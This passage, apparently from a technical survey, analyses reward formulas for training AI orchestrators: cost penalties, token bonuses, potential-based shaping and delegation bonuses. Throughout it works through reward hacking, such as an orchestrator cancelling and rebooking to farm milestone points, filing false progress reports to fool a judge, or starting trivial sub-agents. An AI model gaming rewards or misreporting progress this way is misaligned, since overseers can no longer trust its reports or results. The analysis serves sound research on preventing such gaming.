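Here *b* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *ĉ* is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is 0.1. A correct answer therefore earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost. A wrong answer earns only *F*, a credit of at most 0.10 for writing a plan in a valid format. *F* does not depend on cost, so the orchestrator gains nothing by lowering the cost of a failed run. Even at the highest cost, a correct answer earns at least 0.8 more than any wrong answer.

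To get *ĉ*, Cui and colleagues take the square root of the run's cost and scale it against the last 1,000 runs. The square root makes savings count for more on cheap runs, so going from 4 cents to 1 cent counts as much as going from 36 cents to 25. As the orchestrator gets cheaper, so do the runs it is measured against, and a cost that once looked low starts to look high, which keeps up the pressure to economize. For the same reason, an orchestrator that is expensive on every run soon looks average.

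Gating applies the step penalty only when the orchestrator succeeds, so the expected reward for continuing is *p*(*S* − *ck*). This is never negative as long as the reward for success exceeds the total step penalty, so quitting is never better than continuing. When every attempt in a group fails, the cost term is zero for all of them, so it doesn't lead GRPO to favour the shortest failure.

A gated reward does not penalize spending on failed runs. An orchestrator with a 1% chance of success so has an incentive to spend as much as it can, and a company that deploys it pays for the failed runs too. A gated reward therefore also needs a hard limit on each run. Cui and colleagues stop every run after eight turns.

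Nor does a gate stop the orchestrator from trading accuracy for economy. It guarantees that any success scores higher than any failure, but the orchestrator chooses between plans before it knows which ones will succeed. Suppose a costly plan works with probability *p* and a cheap one with probability *q*. If a success earns *S* plus a bonus of up to *B* for being cheap, the cheap plan can win whenever:

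*q* ÷ *p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *B*)

In Cui and colleagues' formula, *S* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.1, leaving out the format credit. The cheap plan therefore has to succeed at least 90% as often as the costly one, a fairly strict limit. A larger gated bonus would favor cheap plans even if they succeeded much less often.

The results, from a trained orchestrator on 13 benchmarks, make it hard to tell how much the gate itself contributes. Cui and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good runs, which gave 61.3% accuracy at 16.9 cents per question. Ordinary GRPO then raised accuracy to 74.5% at 16.1 cents. According to their appendix, the reward at that stage was the success score minus α times the cost, with no gate, so a small ungated cost penalty did not push the model into cheap wrong answers. The complete method reached 77.0% at 10.1 cents, but it also changed how the runs branch and how each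 turn earns credit, and the appendix describes its per-turn score as subtracting a further ungated cost.

Another comparison by Cui and colleagues suggests that a cost term can be weaker than it looks. During training, they hid the models' names, so the orchestrator saw only labels such as "worker 1" and had to learn from results what each model could do. When they revealed the names in the GRPO version, accuracy rose by less than one point in each domain, while the cost per question rose from 16.1 to 81.6 cents. They conclude that the orchestrator used brand names as a shortcut. The cost term, which could remove at most a tenth of the reward, did not prevent this, and the moving cost scale may have made the problem worse.

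### A bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Chen and colleagues give a bonus for low token use instead of a penalty for high use, and they limit it at both ends. Each task has a lower and an upper cost bound, and both stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning:

token bonus = *g* × (upper bound − cost) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound), with the fraction held between 0 and 1

The factor *g* is 1 for a correct answer and a smaller number, ρ, for a plan that runs but gives a wrong answer. The total reward is the task score plus 1.5 times the token bonus, minus 0.1 times the penalty for the plan's shape. An invalid plan gets a fixed negative reward.

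Suppose the bounds are 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. A correct run that uses 3,000 tokens gets half of the full bonus, or 0.75. Cutting a run from 1,000 tokens to 200 doesn't increase the bonus, so the bonus gives no incentive to shorten a plan that is already short. A run of 50,000 tokens gets the same zero bonus as one of 5,000. This avoids a large penalty on hard tasks, but it also means that an orchestrator far above the upper bound gains nothing from a moderate saving.

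This gate is partial because ρ can be above zero, so a low-cost wrong answer can still earn some reward. The weight is a larger issue. If a correct answer is worth 1 and ρ is 0, the inequality above shows that a low-cost plan can beat a high-cost one while succeeding only 40% as often. At a weight of 3, it can win while succeeding only 25% as often, and any positive ρ would lower these percentages further. These are the worst trades the formula allows, and whether an orchestrator makes them depends on which plans are available.

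Chen and colleagues trained orchestrators with three weights and tested each on general multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The token counts are weighted averages per task.

| Weight of the token bonus | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.0%, 3,212 tokens | 94.7%, 4,801 tokens | 86.2%, 2,964 tokens |
| 1.5 | 84.3%, 2,148 tokens | 94.3%, 3,362 tokens | 86.2%, 2,056 tokens |
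| 3.0 | 72.2%, 1,645 tokens | 86.2%, 2,455 tokens | 77.6%, 1,444 tokens |

This is the most direct measurement here of how a cost term affects a trained orchestrator. Doubling the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 cut token use by 30% to 33% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Doubling it again cut token use by another 23% to 30%, but accuracy fell by 8 to 12 points, a drop that a designer could not have predicted from the first doubling. The first doubling seems to have removed unnecessary work, and the second seems to have removed work that the answers needed.

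The results don't show which failure was responsible. The orchestrators may have chosen smaller models, used fewer agents or passed less information between them, any of which would save tokens. The penalty on the plan's shape had a similar but milder effect. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced token use by 5% to 12% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

Chen and colleagues also saved tokens without increasing the penalty. During training, their method changes one detail of a plan (removing a link between two agents, replacing an agent's specific instructions with generic ones, or choosing a smaller model) and runs the altered version. The difference in reward shows whether that detail was worth keeping, and the update applies only to the part of the plan that changed. Compared with GRPO alone under the same reward, the method cut token use by 10% to 32% on the three benchmarks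 and raised accuracy by about one point, but it needed 21.6% more tokens during training. Some of the waste that designers try to remove with penalties may therefore persist because GRPO gives every part of a plan the same credit.

### A budget that comes and goes

The Kimi Team found that models trained under a fixed token budget often could not make use of a larger one. They still cut their reasoning short when given more tokens for a harder problem. The team calls this length-overfitting and addresses it with Toggle, a training rule that switches between two phases after a set number of training iterations.

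In the standard phase, a response earns its ordinary reward, and the only limit on its length is the maximum the system allows. In the budget phase:

reward = the ordinary reward, if the group's average accuracy is below a threshold or the response is within budget

reward = 0 otherwise

Each problem has its own budget, which is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses to that problem. The team calculates the budget at the start of training and keeps it fixed, so the model has to match lengths at which it has already succeeded.

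In an example with an invented accuracy threshold of 50%, a model gives eight responses to one problem. Six are correct, but two of those six are over budget. The group's accuracy is 75%, so the budget applies. Four responses earn 1 and four earn 0, and the two long correct answers receive the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. In the standard phase, all six correct answers have a positive advantage. If only three of the eight had been correct, the accuracy would be 37.5% and the budget would not apply in either phase. The budget therefore does not penalize long responses to problems the model usually gets wrong, which are where a step penalty does most harm.

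Toggle cut output tokens by 25% to 30% on average, with little effect on performance. Repeated checking and mechanical calculation became much less common. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened the model's answers to general science and knowledge questions. These results come from a single reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, so how well Toggle would work for an orchestrator remains an open question. An orchestrator's token budget would also have to include its sub-agents' tokens, because otherwise the orchestrator could meet the budget by delegating its reasoning to them.

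### A comparison of four rewards

Normann and colleagues compared a bonus for using few rounds with a bonus for using little time, on the single terminal agent described earlier. They trained it from the same starting point with each of four rewards. The basic reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure, with a small penalty for malformed tool calls. The round bonus added at most 1 for finishing in few of the 20 rounds allowed, and the time bonus added at most 0.1 for finishing quickly. Both bonuses were gated. Every 100 training steps, they tested each agent in 100 runs on tasks not used in training.

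| Reward | Success at the selected checkpoint | Success within 5 rounds at that checkpoint | Success at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 88% | 50% | 83% |
| Basic + round bonus | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Basic + cost bonus | 90% | 67% | 87% |
| Basic + both | 87% | 63% | 79% |

(Success means finishing within 20 rounds, except in the middle column.)

At their best, the four agents were almost equally reliable, and the round bonus alone made the agent much faster. With further training, all four became less successful on the unfamiliar tasks, while success on the training tasks stayed high. Adding the round bonus lowered final success on the unfamiliar tasks by 8 percentage points in both comparisons, from 83% to 75% and from 87% to 79%. Normann and colleagues suggest that the agents learned a shortcut from the bonus. Both agents trained with it often tried familiar solutions in the first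 round, before seeing any evidence that these would work. This saves rounds on tasks that resemble the training set but wastes them on others.

With 100 test runs per checkpoint, a gap of 8 points between two results has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points, so neither comparison is convincing by itself. The two comparisons together average a gap of 8 points with a standard error of about 4, which is suggestive. More test runs would reduce that error, but they would not measure how much the result might change if the researchers repeated the training. The peaks of 87% to 90% are too close to rank.

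The round bonus was also ten times as large as the cost bonus. A success was worth 2 more than a failure, so with a round bonus of nearly 1, a very fast approach could earn more reward than a slow one while succeeding only about 68% as often. With the cost bonus, the figure was about 95%. Normann and colleagues did not vary these weights, so the agents may have done worse because the round bonus was larger rather than because it counted rounds.

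## Progress rewards

Unlike step penalties, which only subtract reward, a progress reward adds reward for intermediate results. This lets the orchestrator learn from runs that fail, but it also lets the orchestrator collect reward without succeeding.

### A cycle that pays

The travel desk gives the orchestrator 1 point each time it reaches a milestone, including holding a reservation. The orchestrator can have the booking sub-agent cancel the reservation and then hold it again, which takes two steps, loses 0.5 points and gains 1. The honest run leaves 12 of its 20 steps unused, enough for six of these cycles. A run that completes all six before paying reaches nine milestones in 20 steps and earns 10 + 9 − 5 = 14 points, compared with 11 for the honest run.

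The best policy under this formula is therefore to stall and then succeed. The traveller still gets a seat (assuming that cancelling is free and the fare doesn't change), so a stricter success check wouldn't detect the problem. GRPO can start reinforcing this behaviour from a single instance. If three rollouts book without cancelling and one happens to cancel and rebook once, the rewards are 11, 11, 11 and 11.5, and the fourth rollout gets an advantage of 1.73.

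On hard tasks, the orchestrator earns more reward by never finishing. Once it holds a reservation, finishing takes four steps, which carry a total penalty of 1. It receives 1 for the itinerary and another 10 if the trip succeeds, so the expected net reward for finishing is 10 times the chance of success. Using the same four steps for two more cycles earns a certain net reward of 1. Finishing is therefore worth more only if the chance of success is above 10%.

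A discount helps only if it is steep. With γ at 0.99, the first cycle still gains about 0.30 after allowing for the delay to the success bonus, while with γ at 0.95 it loses about 0.37. Rewarding each milestone only once removes all gain from repeating the cycle, but the orchestrator can still earn the point by holding a reservation that the traveller can't use.

### Two agents that went in circles

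In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

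OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

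The travel desk's orchestrator would at least finish most trips, because its formula has a separate success bonus and a limit of 20 steps. In all three cases, though, the agent gains reward for moving forward and loses none for moving back. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain the boat's behaviour this way in *Specification gaming*. They describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards its real goal, and note that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based.

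### Paying for the change in a score

Potential-based shaping comes from the paper that Klassen's slides present. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start with a function Φ that gives every state a score, called its potential. The designer can choose any function. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

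Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof for a run of fixed length takes one line. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential after one step, and so on. In a three-step run, the discounted sum of the additions is:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the sum over *T* steps is γ^T × Φ_T − Φ₀. Φ₀ is the same for every attempt at a task, because the orchestrator has not yet acted. If the final potential is zero, the shaping changes the return of every run by −Φ₀. Adding the same constant to every return can't change which policy has the highest expected return. The same argument applies from any state in the middle of a run, so the best action in each state stays the same too.

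If the final potential isn't zero, the orchestrator keeps γ^T × Φ_T, which depends on where it stopped. This is partial credit at the end of the task, and it can make stopping halfway the better choice. Every ending, including a crash or the step limit, has to reset the potential to zero. If only the decision to stop reset it, an orchestrator that had reached two milestones and could no longer succeed would lose 2 points by stopping. It would do better to waste up to seven steps, at a penalty of 0.25 each, until the limit ended the run.

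In the travel-desk example, suppose Φ is the number of milestones currently met, ignoring the discount factor. Cancelling the reservation lowers Φ from 2 to 1 and loses a point, and holding the reservation again earns the point back. The full cycle now loses 0.5 points, the total penalty for its two steps. The table compares the original milestone bonus with the potential-based version.

| Run | Bonus each time | Potential, reset at the end | Potential, not reset |
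|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success, 8 steps | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Six cycles, then success, 20 steps | 14 | 5 | 8 |
| Gives up after 4 steps, 1 milestone | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fails after 20 steps, 2 milestones | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Under both potential-based versions, the orchestrator gains nothing by repeating the cycles. With the reset, each run's total reward is the same as it would be without milestones. The orchestrator loses the 3 points it collected on the last step of a successful run, just as it loses whatever points it collected in a failed one.

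The guarantee applies to the reward formula as written, including any mistakes. A run that skips payment to save a step still scores 0.25 more than the honest run (8.25 against 8), as it did under the original formula. Shaping can't repair a faulty success check, and it doesn't make a run that keeps trying and fails score higher than one that quits early.

Progress rewards that don't take the potential form may still be harmless in a particular task. Ng and colleagues proved that any such reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the task. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every change to the reward that preserves the best policies in a particular task. A one-time milestone bonus might be harmless at one travel desk, but the designer would have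 to check, which isn't necessary with the potential form.

### Why the shaping vanishes under GRPO

Potential-based shaping is useless in basic GRPO for the same reason that it is safe. With no discount and a final potential of zero, it adds the same constant, −Φ₀, to the total reward of every rollout in the group, so the advantages don't change.

The loss is most obvious when every rollout in a group fails. If four rollouts use all 20 steps and fail after reaching zero, one, two and three milestones, the milestone bonus gives them rewards of −5, −4, −3 and −2, and GRPO can learn from the differences. With potential-based shaping they all receive −5, so GRPO learns nothing from the group.

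When each rollout gets a single score, a progress reward either cancels out or changes how the rollouts compare. If it changes the comparison, the designer still has to judge whether that form of partial credit is safe.

A subtler problem arises when the shaping uses a discount factor but the training code sums the rewards without discounting them. With γ = 0.99, the potentials no longer cancel completely, and each step that begins with two milestones in place loses 0.02. These losses are negligible next to a bonus of 10. But if all four rollouts fail after the same number of steps, the losses are the only difference between their total rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into full-sized advantages. The update then favours the run that made the least progress or made it latest.

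Shaping can help if training assigns credit turn by turn. Suppose the update for each turn uses only the rewards from that turn onwards. The remaining shaping then sums to −Φ(current state), which differs between turns. Take two decisions, with invented numbers:

- In one run, the chance of success is 90%, and a bad delegation lowers it to 60%.
- In another, the chance is 30%, and a good delegation raises it to 50%.

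With a bonus of 10, the bad decision leads to an average of 6 and the good one to 5. If Φ is the expected bonus in each state, subtracting it (9 for the bad decision and 3 for the good one) gives −3 and +2, so the good decision now ranks higher. Shaping removes the advantage that a turn gets from earlier turns. When training compares alternatives from the same point in a run, as Liu and colleagues do, every alternative starts with the same potential and the shaping cancels again.

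A simpler method scores each turn only by its own immediate reward. This provides feedback at once, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because it covers the sum of rewards over the rest of the run. At the travel desk, paying for the ticket reaches no milestone, so its immediate reward is −0.25 and training would discourage it. Cancelling a reservation for the wrong date would score lower still, at −1.25, even when that is the only way to book the right date.

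### Net progress in ViStep-RL

*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of immediate progress reward to train a single agent that works through a series of images. The agent sees one image at a time and has to save what it will need later. In one type of task, it reads text on several images, stores each result with its source, and then says which image contained a particular word. The agent has no sub-agents, but its problem resembles an orchestrator's because early results matter only if it can use them later.

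Each task has a hidden graph of subgoals, ending in the final answer. A verifier accepts a subgoal only if the evidence for it is valid and all its prerequisites hold. The potential is the share of subgoals that the verifier currently accepts, plus some credit for finding the right stored records before the rest of their evidence checks out. Each action earns:

potential after the action − potential before it − penalty for an error

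An error costs the same as an average subgoal. The final answer is itself a subgoal, so there is no separate success bonus.

Chen, Qin and colleagues prove that losing a subgoal and regaining it earns no net reward, while any error made along the way is still penalized. They also prove a simple relative of the 1999 theorem. Suppose a progress reward depends only on the scores before and after a step, and the rewards along every path that returns to its starting score add up to zero. Let *h*(*x*) be the reward for going from 0 to *x*. Going from 0 to *x* to *y* and back to 0 must earn nothing, so the reward for going from *x* to *y* must be *h*(*y*) − *h*(*x*). Within this class, rewarding changes in *h* is the only way to prevent cycles from earning a net reward.

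They compare the net-progress reward with a cumulative reward, which gives the agent the current potential at every step. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals, an agent completes one per step, and giving the answer ends the run. Under the cumulative reward, an agent that answers at step ten collects 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5, while one that completes nine subgoals and then continues without answering until step 20 collects 14.4. The net-progress reward gives the two agents 1 and 0.9, respectively.

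ViStep-RL meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Its progress term is a difference between potentials, but the final potential is not reset to zero. Resetting it would leave only the error penalties, because the progress term is also the reward for success. The total reward for an episode is therefore the final share of subgoals completed minus the error penalties, which gives incomplete runs partial credit. With ten equal subgoals, a run that never answers can earn 0.9, while an error-free run that completes every subgoal earns the maximum of 1. The completion rate can be as low as 50% when the average return is 0.95, and zero when the average is 0.9.

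The error penalty also makes the agent cautious. With equal weights, a correct answer adds one subgoal's share to the reward and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. If only the answer remains, an agent that maximizes total reward should give one only when it is more than 50% sure. This follows from the formula, but Chen, Qin and colleagues do not test whether agents behave this way.

The training update departs further from the theorem because it uses each action's immediate reward. A positive reward makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, while comparison with other actions at a similar stage of the same task affects only the size of the change. Actions that earn zero have no effect on the update, so an unrewarded but necessary step is at least not discouraged, as payment would be at the travel desk. The hidden graph also covers most of what the task needs,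 so there are fewer such steps.

On 200 test episodes, a 7-billion-parameter model completed every subgoal in 46.5% of cases after learning to imitate correct runs. Further training gave these completion rates:

| Reward | One score per rollout | Each action scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Net progress | 54.0% | 60.0% |

In the left column, the progress reward raised completion by 5.5 points even with one score per rollout. This is consistent with the cancellation result, since the progress reward doesn't cancel when the final potential stays in the total. GRPO therefore receives partial credit and error penalties that the answer-only reward lacks. The progress reward also reinforces exactly what the completion rate measures, so the share of correct final answers is a more neutral test. That share rose from 58.0% with standard GRPO to 67.5% with the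 full method.

The individual gaps are less certain than the overall gain. The full method improves on imitation by 13.5 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 19 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points between two cells is about the smallest difference detectable with 200 episodes. The main training runs also used a single random seed.

A separate set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model compared forms of the reward on 500 episodes. Completion was 25.8% with the net progress reward, 23.8% with no progress reward, and 22.6% with the cumulative progress reward. The gap between the net and cumulative rewards has a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points. Rewarding the same progress repeatedly seems to have done slightly worse than not rewarding progress at all, although the difference is only six episodes. Completion was still 24.6% with randomly arranged prerequisites, so most of the benefit may not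 depend on getting the graph right.

### Answer improvement in PFedMA

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PFedMA*, trained an actual orchestrator with a progress reward. Their system is for clients, such as hospitals, that can't pool their private data. In each round, a 3-billion-parameter orchestrator chooses which clients' agents to consult, combines their replies into a current answer, and rewrites the question for the next round or stops. The reward for each round is:

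change in answer quality − average risk − (agents called ÷ maximum allowed per round)

Answer quality is 1 if the current answer matches the correct one exactly. Otherwise it is a score between 0 and 1 based on the words the two answers share. The risk term covers suspicious instructions, weak evidence and disagreement between agents. At the end of the run, a correct answer adds another 1, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and bad formatting subtracts 1.

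Only the first term has the potential form. Without a discount, the changes in quality add up to the final quality, because quality starts at 0. An orchestrator gains nothing by switching from a right answer to a wrong one and back. But the total still includes the final quality, so this term too amounts to a larger success bonus with partial credit for near-misses. That credit can be large when quality is measured by word overlap. If the correct answer is "The flight leaves at 15:05" and the orchestrator answers "The flight leaves at 14:05", four of the five words match and the quality is 0.8.

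The other two terms are penalties applied in every round. They are never positive, so they can't create a cycle that gains reward, but they do change the best policy, as a step penalty would. Turning an answer with no overlap into a correct one gains 3 points, 2 from the final answer and 1 from the change in quality. As an invented example, suppose the limit is four agents and the average risk is 0.1. A last round that calls all four agents has a penalty of 1.1, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of fixing the answer is above about 37%. Calling one agent has a penalty of 0.35, and the threshold is about 12%.

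This may be what Li and colleagues want, since extra calls cost money and unreliable agents do harm, but the theorem doesn't guard against setting such terms too high. The risk term also gives the orchestrator a reason to avoid disagreement, because two agents that reach different conclusions both raise the risk, while an agent consulted alone gets a disagreement score of zero. On a difficult medical question, the second opinion that lowers the reward most may be the most useful.

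Li and colleagues trained the orchestrator with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO. PPO usually trains a second model, the critic, to predict the remaining reward from each point in a run. PPO can therefore credit individual rounds, so the timing of a progress reward can matter even when the total is the same.

The trained system averaged 78.9 across six benchmarks, against 76.3 for the best competing system. In the main ablations, performance fell when either the orchestrator's memory of how each agent had performed or its rewriting of the question was removed, but none of these ablations removed a reward term. The results therefore show that an orchestrator can learn with this reward, but not whether rewarding improvement in each round works better than rewarding only the final answer.

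### When the progress score is wrong

Li and colleagues measure progress against a known answer, and Chen, Qin and colleagues measure it against a known graph of subgoals. Many tasks that companies give to orchestrators have neither. For those tasks, a designer might ask a language model to judge progress or train a model to predict it, but the orchestrator can learn to raise that model's score without making progress.

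Learned rewards have failed this way before. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked to the evaluator as if it was holding it. An orchestrator might similarly learn to write confident status reports. A judge that reads "hotel confirmed, payment in progress" in the record of a run may raise the score before anyone has contacted the hotel.

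Potential-based shaping offers some protection here, because the theorem holds for any function Φ, including a bad one. If a false report raises the score by 2, the orchestrator loses those 2 points by the end of the run. Misleading potentials can slow learning, but they don't change the best policy. This protection depends on conditions that the 2026 designs relax. When the final potential stays in the total, the orchestrator keeps the reward for any false report that isn't corrected before the run ends. When training uses immediate rewards, a false report is rewarded at once, and the later correction is applied to a different action.

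The judge's scores also have to be consistent, because the points added for reaching a state must equal the points subtracted on leaving it. If the judge gives the same record 6 the first time and 5 the second, the orchestrator keeps a point it didn't earn. Scoring each state once and storing the number avoids this. Chen, Qin and colleagues show that with stored scores, the error in the total depends only on the errors in the first and last scores, however long the run. Under a cumulative reward, an error of the same size counts again at every step.

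Designers can easily make the mistake of asking the judge to rate each turn's usefulness from 0 to 1. These ratings are never negative, so they are not changes in a potential, and the agent can again collect reward by repeatedly cancelling and rebooking. A judge that sees only the latest turn could reasonably give 0 for cancelling a reservation and 1 for holding one. A designer who still wants these ratings can reduce their weight to zero during training, as the Kimi Team does with its extra terms, so that they guide early learning but do not reward the finished policy.

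Automatic measures of activity can also mislead. When Chen, Qin and colleagues corrupted the records their trained 3-billion-parameter agent had stored, 60% of its tool calls still succeeded, but its share of correct answers fell from 21% to 3.5% and it fully completed none of the 200 episodes. A progress reward for successful tool calls would have kept rewarding this agent for retrieving records that no longer supported an answer.

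PFedMA's risk term is open to the same problem. A frozen 3-billion-parameter model judges whether each agent's evidence looks verifiable, using only the text the agent supplies. An agent that invents a convincing citation could therefore score as less risky than one that admits its evidence is weak. Since the orchestrator receives a smaller penalty for consulting low-risk agents, the reward would favor the first agent, at least until the answers turned out to be wrong.

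## Bonuses for delegating and for parallel work

A delegation bonus rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents or running them in parallel, whether or not that helps with the task, whereas a progress reward depends on intermediate results. Designers use the bonus because an orchestrator that stops delegating early in training never learns how well delegation could work.

### Serial collapse

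*Kimi K2.5* uses the term *serial collapse* for when an orchestrator that could run sub-agents in parallel settles into doing everything itself. The Kimi Team calls this a local optimum, where small changes to the policy make it worse even though a very different policy would be better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orchestrator can research a trip itself or divide the research among sub-agents. Working alone, it succeeds 60% of the time. At first, delegating succeeds only 40% of the time, because the orchestrator writes vague instructions and combines the results badly, but with practice delegating would succeed 90% of the time. If success earns a reward of 10 and failure earns nothing, working alone initially earns an average of 6 and delegating earns 4. Training therefore makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator may stop delegating before it has practiced enough to do it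 well.

A bonus of more than 2 for delegating would make the average reward higher for delegating than for working alone. The bonus becomes unnecessary once delegated runs succeed more than 60% of the time. A permanent bonus of 2 would lead the orchestrator to delegate even on tasks where this lowered its chance of success by up to 20 percentage points.

Zhang points out that a successful run with a sub-agent does not show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without one. A GRPO group that mixes delegated and undelegated runs gives a rough comparison, but after a serial collapse the group no longer contains any delegated runs.

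The Kimi Team gives no figures for how often its orchestrators collapsed. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, in a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator called ParaManager that can make up to four calls to agents or tools in each of up to 12 rounds. When reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, the model seldom wrote calls that the software could execute, and most runs ended in errors. It drifted into answering in a single turn without tools. A model that had first learned to imitate 4,470 successful runs, with a preference for runs that recovered from tool failures, did not collapse.

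ParaManager's reward includes a bonus for parallel calls, and Yuan and colleagues mention no change to the reward for this comparison, so the bonus was probably in place and failed to prevent the collapse. The design may also have made stopping immediately more rewarding than usual, because a frozen 20-billion-parameter model writes the final answer from the record of the run and can still solve the problem if the orchestrator does nothing.

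### The Kimi K2.5 reward

The reward for the Kimi orchestrator has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × bonus for starting sub-agents + λ₂ × share of sub-agents that finish + task outcome

The task outcome measures whether the final result solves the task and how good that result is. The bonus for starting sub-agents is meant to prevent serial collapse by rewarding the orchestrator for trying parallel work before it can do it well.

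That bonus can lead to a form of reward hacking that *Kimi K2.5* calls *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task meaningfully. This increases parallel activity but leaves the real work undone. The finish term is meant to prevent this by rewarding the orchestrator only for subtasks that its sub-agents complete. A sub-agent with a vague or impossible assignment is less likely to finish, so starting one tends to lower the share of subtasks completed.

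The table applies the formula, with invented weights, to four successful runs. Each sub-agent started adds 0.2 to the reward, up to ten sub-agents. The finish term adds 2 if all the started sub-agents finish and proportionally less otherwise, and success adds 10.

| Run | Reward without the finish term | Reward with the finish term |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 10 | 10 |
| Three useful subtasks, all finished | 10.6 | 12.6 |
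| Ten vague subtasks, two finished | 12 | 12.4 |
| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished | 12 | 14 |

With these numbers, the finish term lowers the reward for vague subtasks from well above that for useful ones to slightly below it. But trivial subtasks still earn the full finish term. The travel desk's orchestrator could ask ten sub-agents to repeat details such as the destination, the date and the traveller's name, and then do the real work itself. All ten would finish, and a stricter check on each subtask would not help, because they would have done exactly what the orchestrator asked.

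The finish term can discourage useful delegation. Suppose the orchestrator has two subtasks that are certain to finish and considers delegating a third, harder one that finishes half the time. Starting it earns 0.2 but lowers the average finish share from 100% to 83%, which loses 0.33. A trivial third subtask would earn the 0.2 and lose nothing. The orchestrator therefore earns more reward by delegating the easy parts and keeping the hard ones, unless delegating a hard part raises the chance of overall success enough to make up the difference.

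Zhang describes the same problem with tools: models rewarded for successful tool calls make many redundant ones. (ToolOrchestra also rewards some calls, but only those to tools the user prefers.) Zhang names two systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that address this by making the tool reward depend on the outcome of the task. The same condition on a delegation bonus would remove the reward for trivial delegation in failed runs, but not in successful ones. All four runs in the table succeeded, so their rewards would not change.

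Zhang describes the first bonus differently, as a reward for speedup over a serial baseline. Trivial sub-agents would earn nothing under that version, because they speed nothing up. But *Kimi K2.5* labels the term an "instantiation reward" and explains it as an incentive to create sub-agents, and Moonshot AI, the company behind the model, uses the same label in its announcement. The company's description is more authoritative than Zhang's.

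The formula may not apply to later Kimi models. Zhang reports that the next version, K2.6, uses up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Zhang treats those numbers as evidence about deployment and gives no reward formula for K2.6.

### Removing the bonuses during training

The Kimi Team anneals both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the task outcome. Annealing is the main protection against trivial subtasks in this formula, since the finish term can't prevent them.

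Annealing works for the Kimi Team partly because its update does not divide by the standard deviation, so smaller bonuses have a smaller effect. Under standard GRPO, which divides by it, shrinking a bonus can be as ineffective as shrinking a step penalty. If four rollouts all fail and only one delegated, using ten trivial sub-agents that finished, that rollout gets the same advantage whether the bonus weights are at their original values or a thousandth of them. A team that copied the annealing but used standard GRPO could keep rewarding trivial delegation in such groups until the weights reached exactly zero.

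Annealing too slowly gives the orchestrator more time to learn trivial delegation, while annealing too fast could bring back serial collapse. Zhang lists the second problem as a failure mode of the Kimi method and gives gradual removal as the remedy. *Kimi K2.5* leaves out the schedule and the starting weights, so other teams can't copy the method exactly. Zhang found no principled way in the literature to choose a schedule, and suggests tying it to a measurable sign that the policy has settled rather than to a number of training steps.

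The Kimi Team plots the level of parallelism during training, and it rises gradually along with accuracy. This suggests that the orchestrator did not return to working alone as the bonuses shrank. But without the schedule for the bonus weights, a reader can't tell which part of the curve came after the weights reached zero, and so can't check whether the orchestrator kept delegating without the bonuses.

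Annealing the bonus removes the reward for a habit, but the habit can remain. If an orchestrator has learned to start five unnecessary sub-agents and they don't harm the result, the reward for the task outcome won't train it to stop. Something else in training has to penalize the unnecessary sub-agents.

### Critical steps

The Kimi Team limits the length of a run in *critical steps*, which approximate how long the run takes when sub-agents work side by side. A run consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents in parallel, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

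critical steps = sum over all stages of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

If the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents that need 3, 9 and 4 steps, the stage has 1 + 9 = 10 critical steps, although the system takes 17 steps in total. The table compares other ways of doing the same 16 steps of work.

| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
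| The orchestrator does everything itself | 16 | 16 |
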